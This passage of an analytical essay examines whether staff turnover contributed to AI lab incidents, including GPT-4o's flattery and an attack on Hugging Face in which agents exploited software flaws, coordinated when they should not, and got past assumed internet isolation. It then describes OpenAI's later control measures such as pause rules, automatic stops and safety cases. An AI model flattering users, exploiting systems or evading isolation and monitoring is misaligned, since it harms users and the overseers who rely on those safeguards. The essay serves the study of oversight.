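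### Where the knowledge was

| Error | Had left | In the building but did not reach the decision | Voiced, but lost the argument | Nobody had it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | No sign | Research on emotional reliance | Testers' unease | How the changes would combine |
| Anthropic's bugs | Possibly, for the workaround | Users' complaints, at first | No sign | The deeper bug |
| Attack on Hugging Face | No sign | The message board seen in May | No sign | Several flaws in the software that agents exploited |

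The most common problem was that useful knowledge existed but did not affect the decision. If these three errors are typical, a lab would gain more by getting warnings to the right people and taking them seriously than by persuading more staff to stay. The radio experiments similarly found that people can keep their individual skills and still lose the ability to use each other's.

The absence of any sign of lost knowledge is weak evidence, though, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic published how long the people involved had been in their jobs. The on-call staff in June could have had three years' experience or three weeks'. The team that saw the message board in May might have told the right person if that person had not recently changed jobs, or everyone might have known whom to tell but thought the message board wasn't important.

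### Why postmortems rarely blame turnover

Labs choose which errors to publish and how to explain them. Investigators usually begin a postmortem with what the software did, because logs record that in detail, and work backwards until they find something engineers can fix. Logs don't record that someone would have asked a colleague for advice if that colleague had not left. Companies also have reasons not to blame an accident on a reorganisation, especially if they face lawsuits or are preparing to sell shares.

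The two OpenAI accounts and the Anthropic one do not mention turnover, but this barely counts against the idea that turnover matters. If turnover contributes to half of all errors, and labs name it in only one in ten of those cases, the chance that three accounts in a row would not mention it is 86%. If labs named it in nine in ten of those cases, the chance would fall to 17%. Nobody knows the true rate, but it is probably closer to one in ten.

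Outside investigators could help answer this question, but they have not yet had the chance to study it. Wijk and colleagues, two from the testing organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and studied more than a thousand records of what agents did. Their agreement with the company covered events from 26 June to 13 July and excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. It therefore did not cover the May sighting, and the only detailed account of how staff handled the warnings comes from OpenAI. The company could also remove non-public information from their report. They stand by their conclusions but acknowledge being aware that they did not want to discourage other labs from inviting investigators.

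OpenAI's own wording shows how much the choice of author can matter. The company writes in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the summary it published the same day, it writes that they "should have".

METR has since argued that independent investigators need to be able to interview staff, run the models involved and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* went further and asked for the same access and editorial independence that the NTSB has. After the door plug accident, NTSB investigators could ask Boeing's mechanics how long they had worked on doors and who had trained them, but nobody has published answers to similar questions about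 an AI lab.

The published record also omits errors that experienced people prevent. If a veteran notices a badly designed safety test before anyone relies on it, the lab fixes the test and has no reason to publish anything. Suppose that ten serious mistakes a year reach a team and its veterans catch nine. The public might hear about one. If half the veterans leave and the rest catch only five, the public might hear about five. Each postmortem would describe a different technical fault, and none would mention that the departed veterans would have caught four of the five. To detect this, a lab would have to record near misses, including who noticed each problem and how.

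### Replacing judgement with rules

After the attack, OpenAI began to rely less on individual judgement about when to stop. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, the on-call staff had confirmed that the activity was real but still advised that the test need not stop. The new rule would require a pause in that situation if the alert counted as severe. The company also promised clearer rules about which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

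A useful rule for a growing company is that when an employee is unsure whether something is dangerous, somebody has to show that it is harmless. An employee who joined last month can follow this rule and doesn't have to persuade colleagues of the danger. Sailors on an aircraft carrier have a similar right to stop flights without proving that they are correct.

OpenAI extended this approach in the autumn. Its *Safety* news page lists Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads, announced on 9 November 2026. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for three stages: research, use by staff and public release. A model needs a review before it moves to the next stage. Models now train without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表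 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). When someone orders a research job to stop, the system stops the model's output within 35 seconds.

The automatic stop is probably the most valuable of these changes for a company with many newcomers, because it doesn't require anyone to recognise the danger. The 35-second halt is less relevant to the June failure, when staff had two weeks to stop the tests and did not think they needed to, but it would matter more in a faster attack. The reviews between stages would also have done little by themselves, since the model behind the attack was still in the research stage and OpenAI never intended to release it. The restrictions within the research stage address the problem more directly.

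All these rules depend on someone deciding in advance what counts as severe. OpenAI's list of warning signs now includes agents coordinating when they shouldn't, because agents did so in July. The company expects future incidents may look different. If the next warning is as unfamiliar as the notes were in May, it may not trigger an alert, and OpenAI would again depend on someone who finds it strange and knows whom to tell.

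Safety cases are meant to cover more of this gap. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that labs should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and doubted they could be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

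Writing a safety case makes people record reasons they might otherwise keep in their heads, which the software studies found missing from code. But a safety case is limited by what its writers and reviewers know. One written for the hacking tests in early July would probably have stated that the agents had no internet access and could not communicate. Its writers might have believed both statements, even though another team at OpenAI had seen evidence against them in May. A reviewer would have had to find that team, or the company would have needed a rule that anyone who sees a safeguard fail must record it where people writing safety cases will look.
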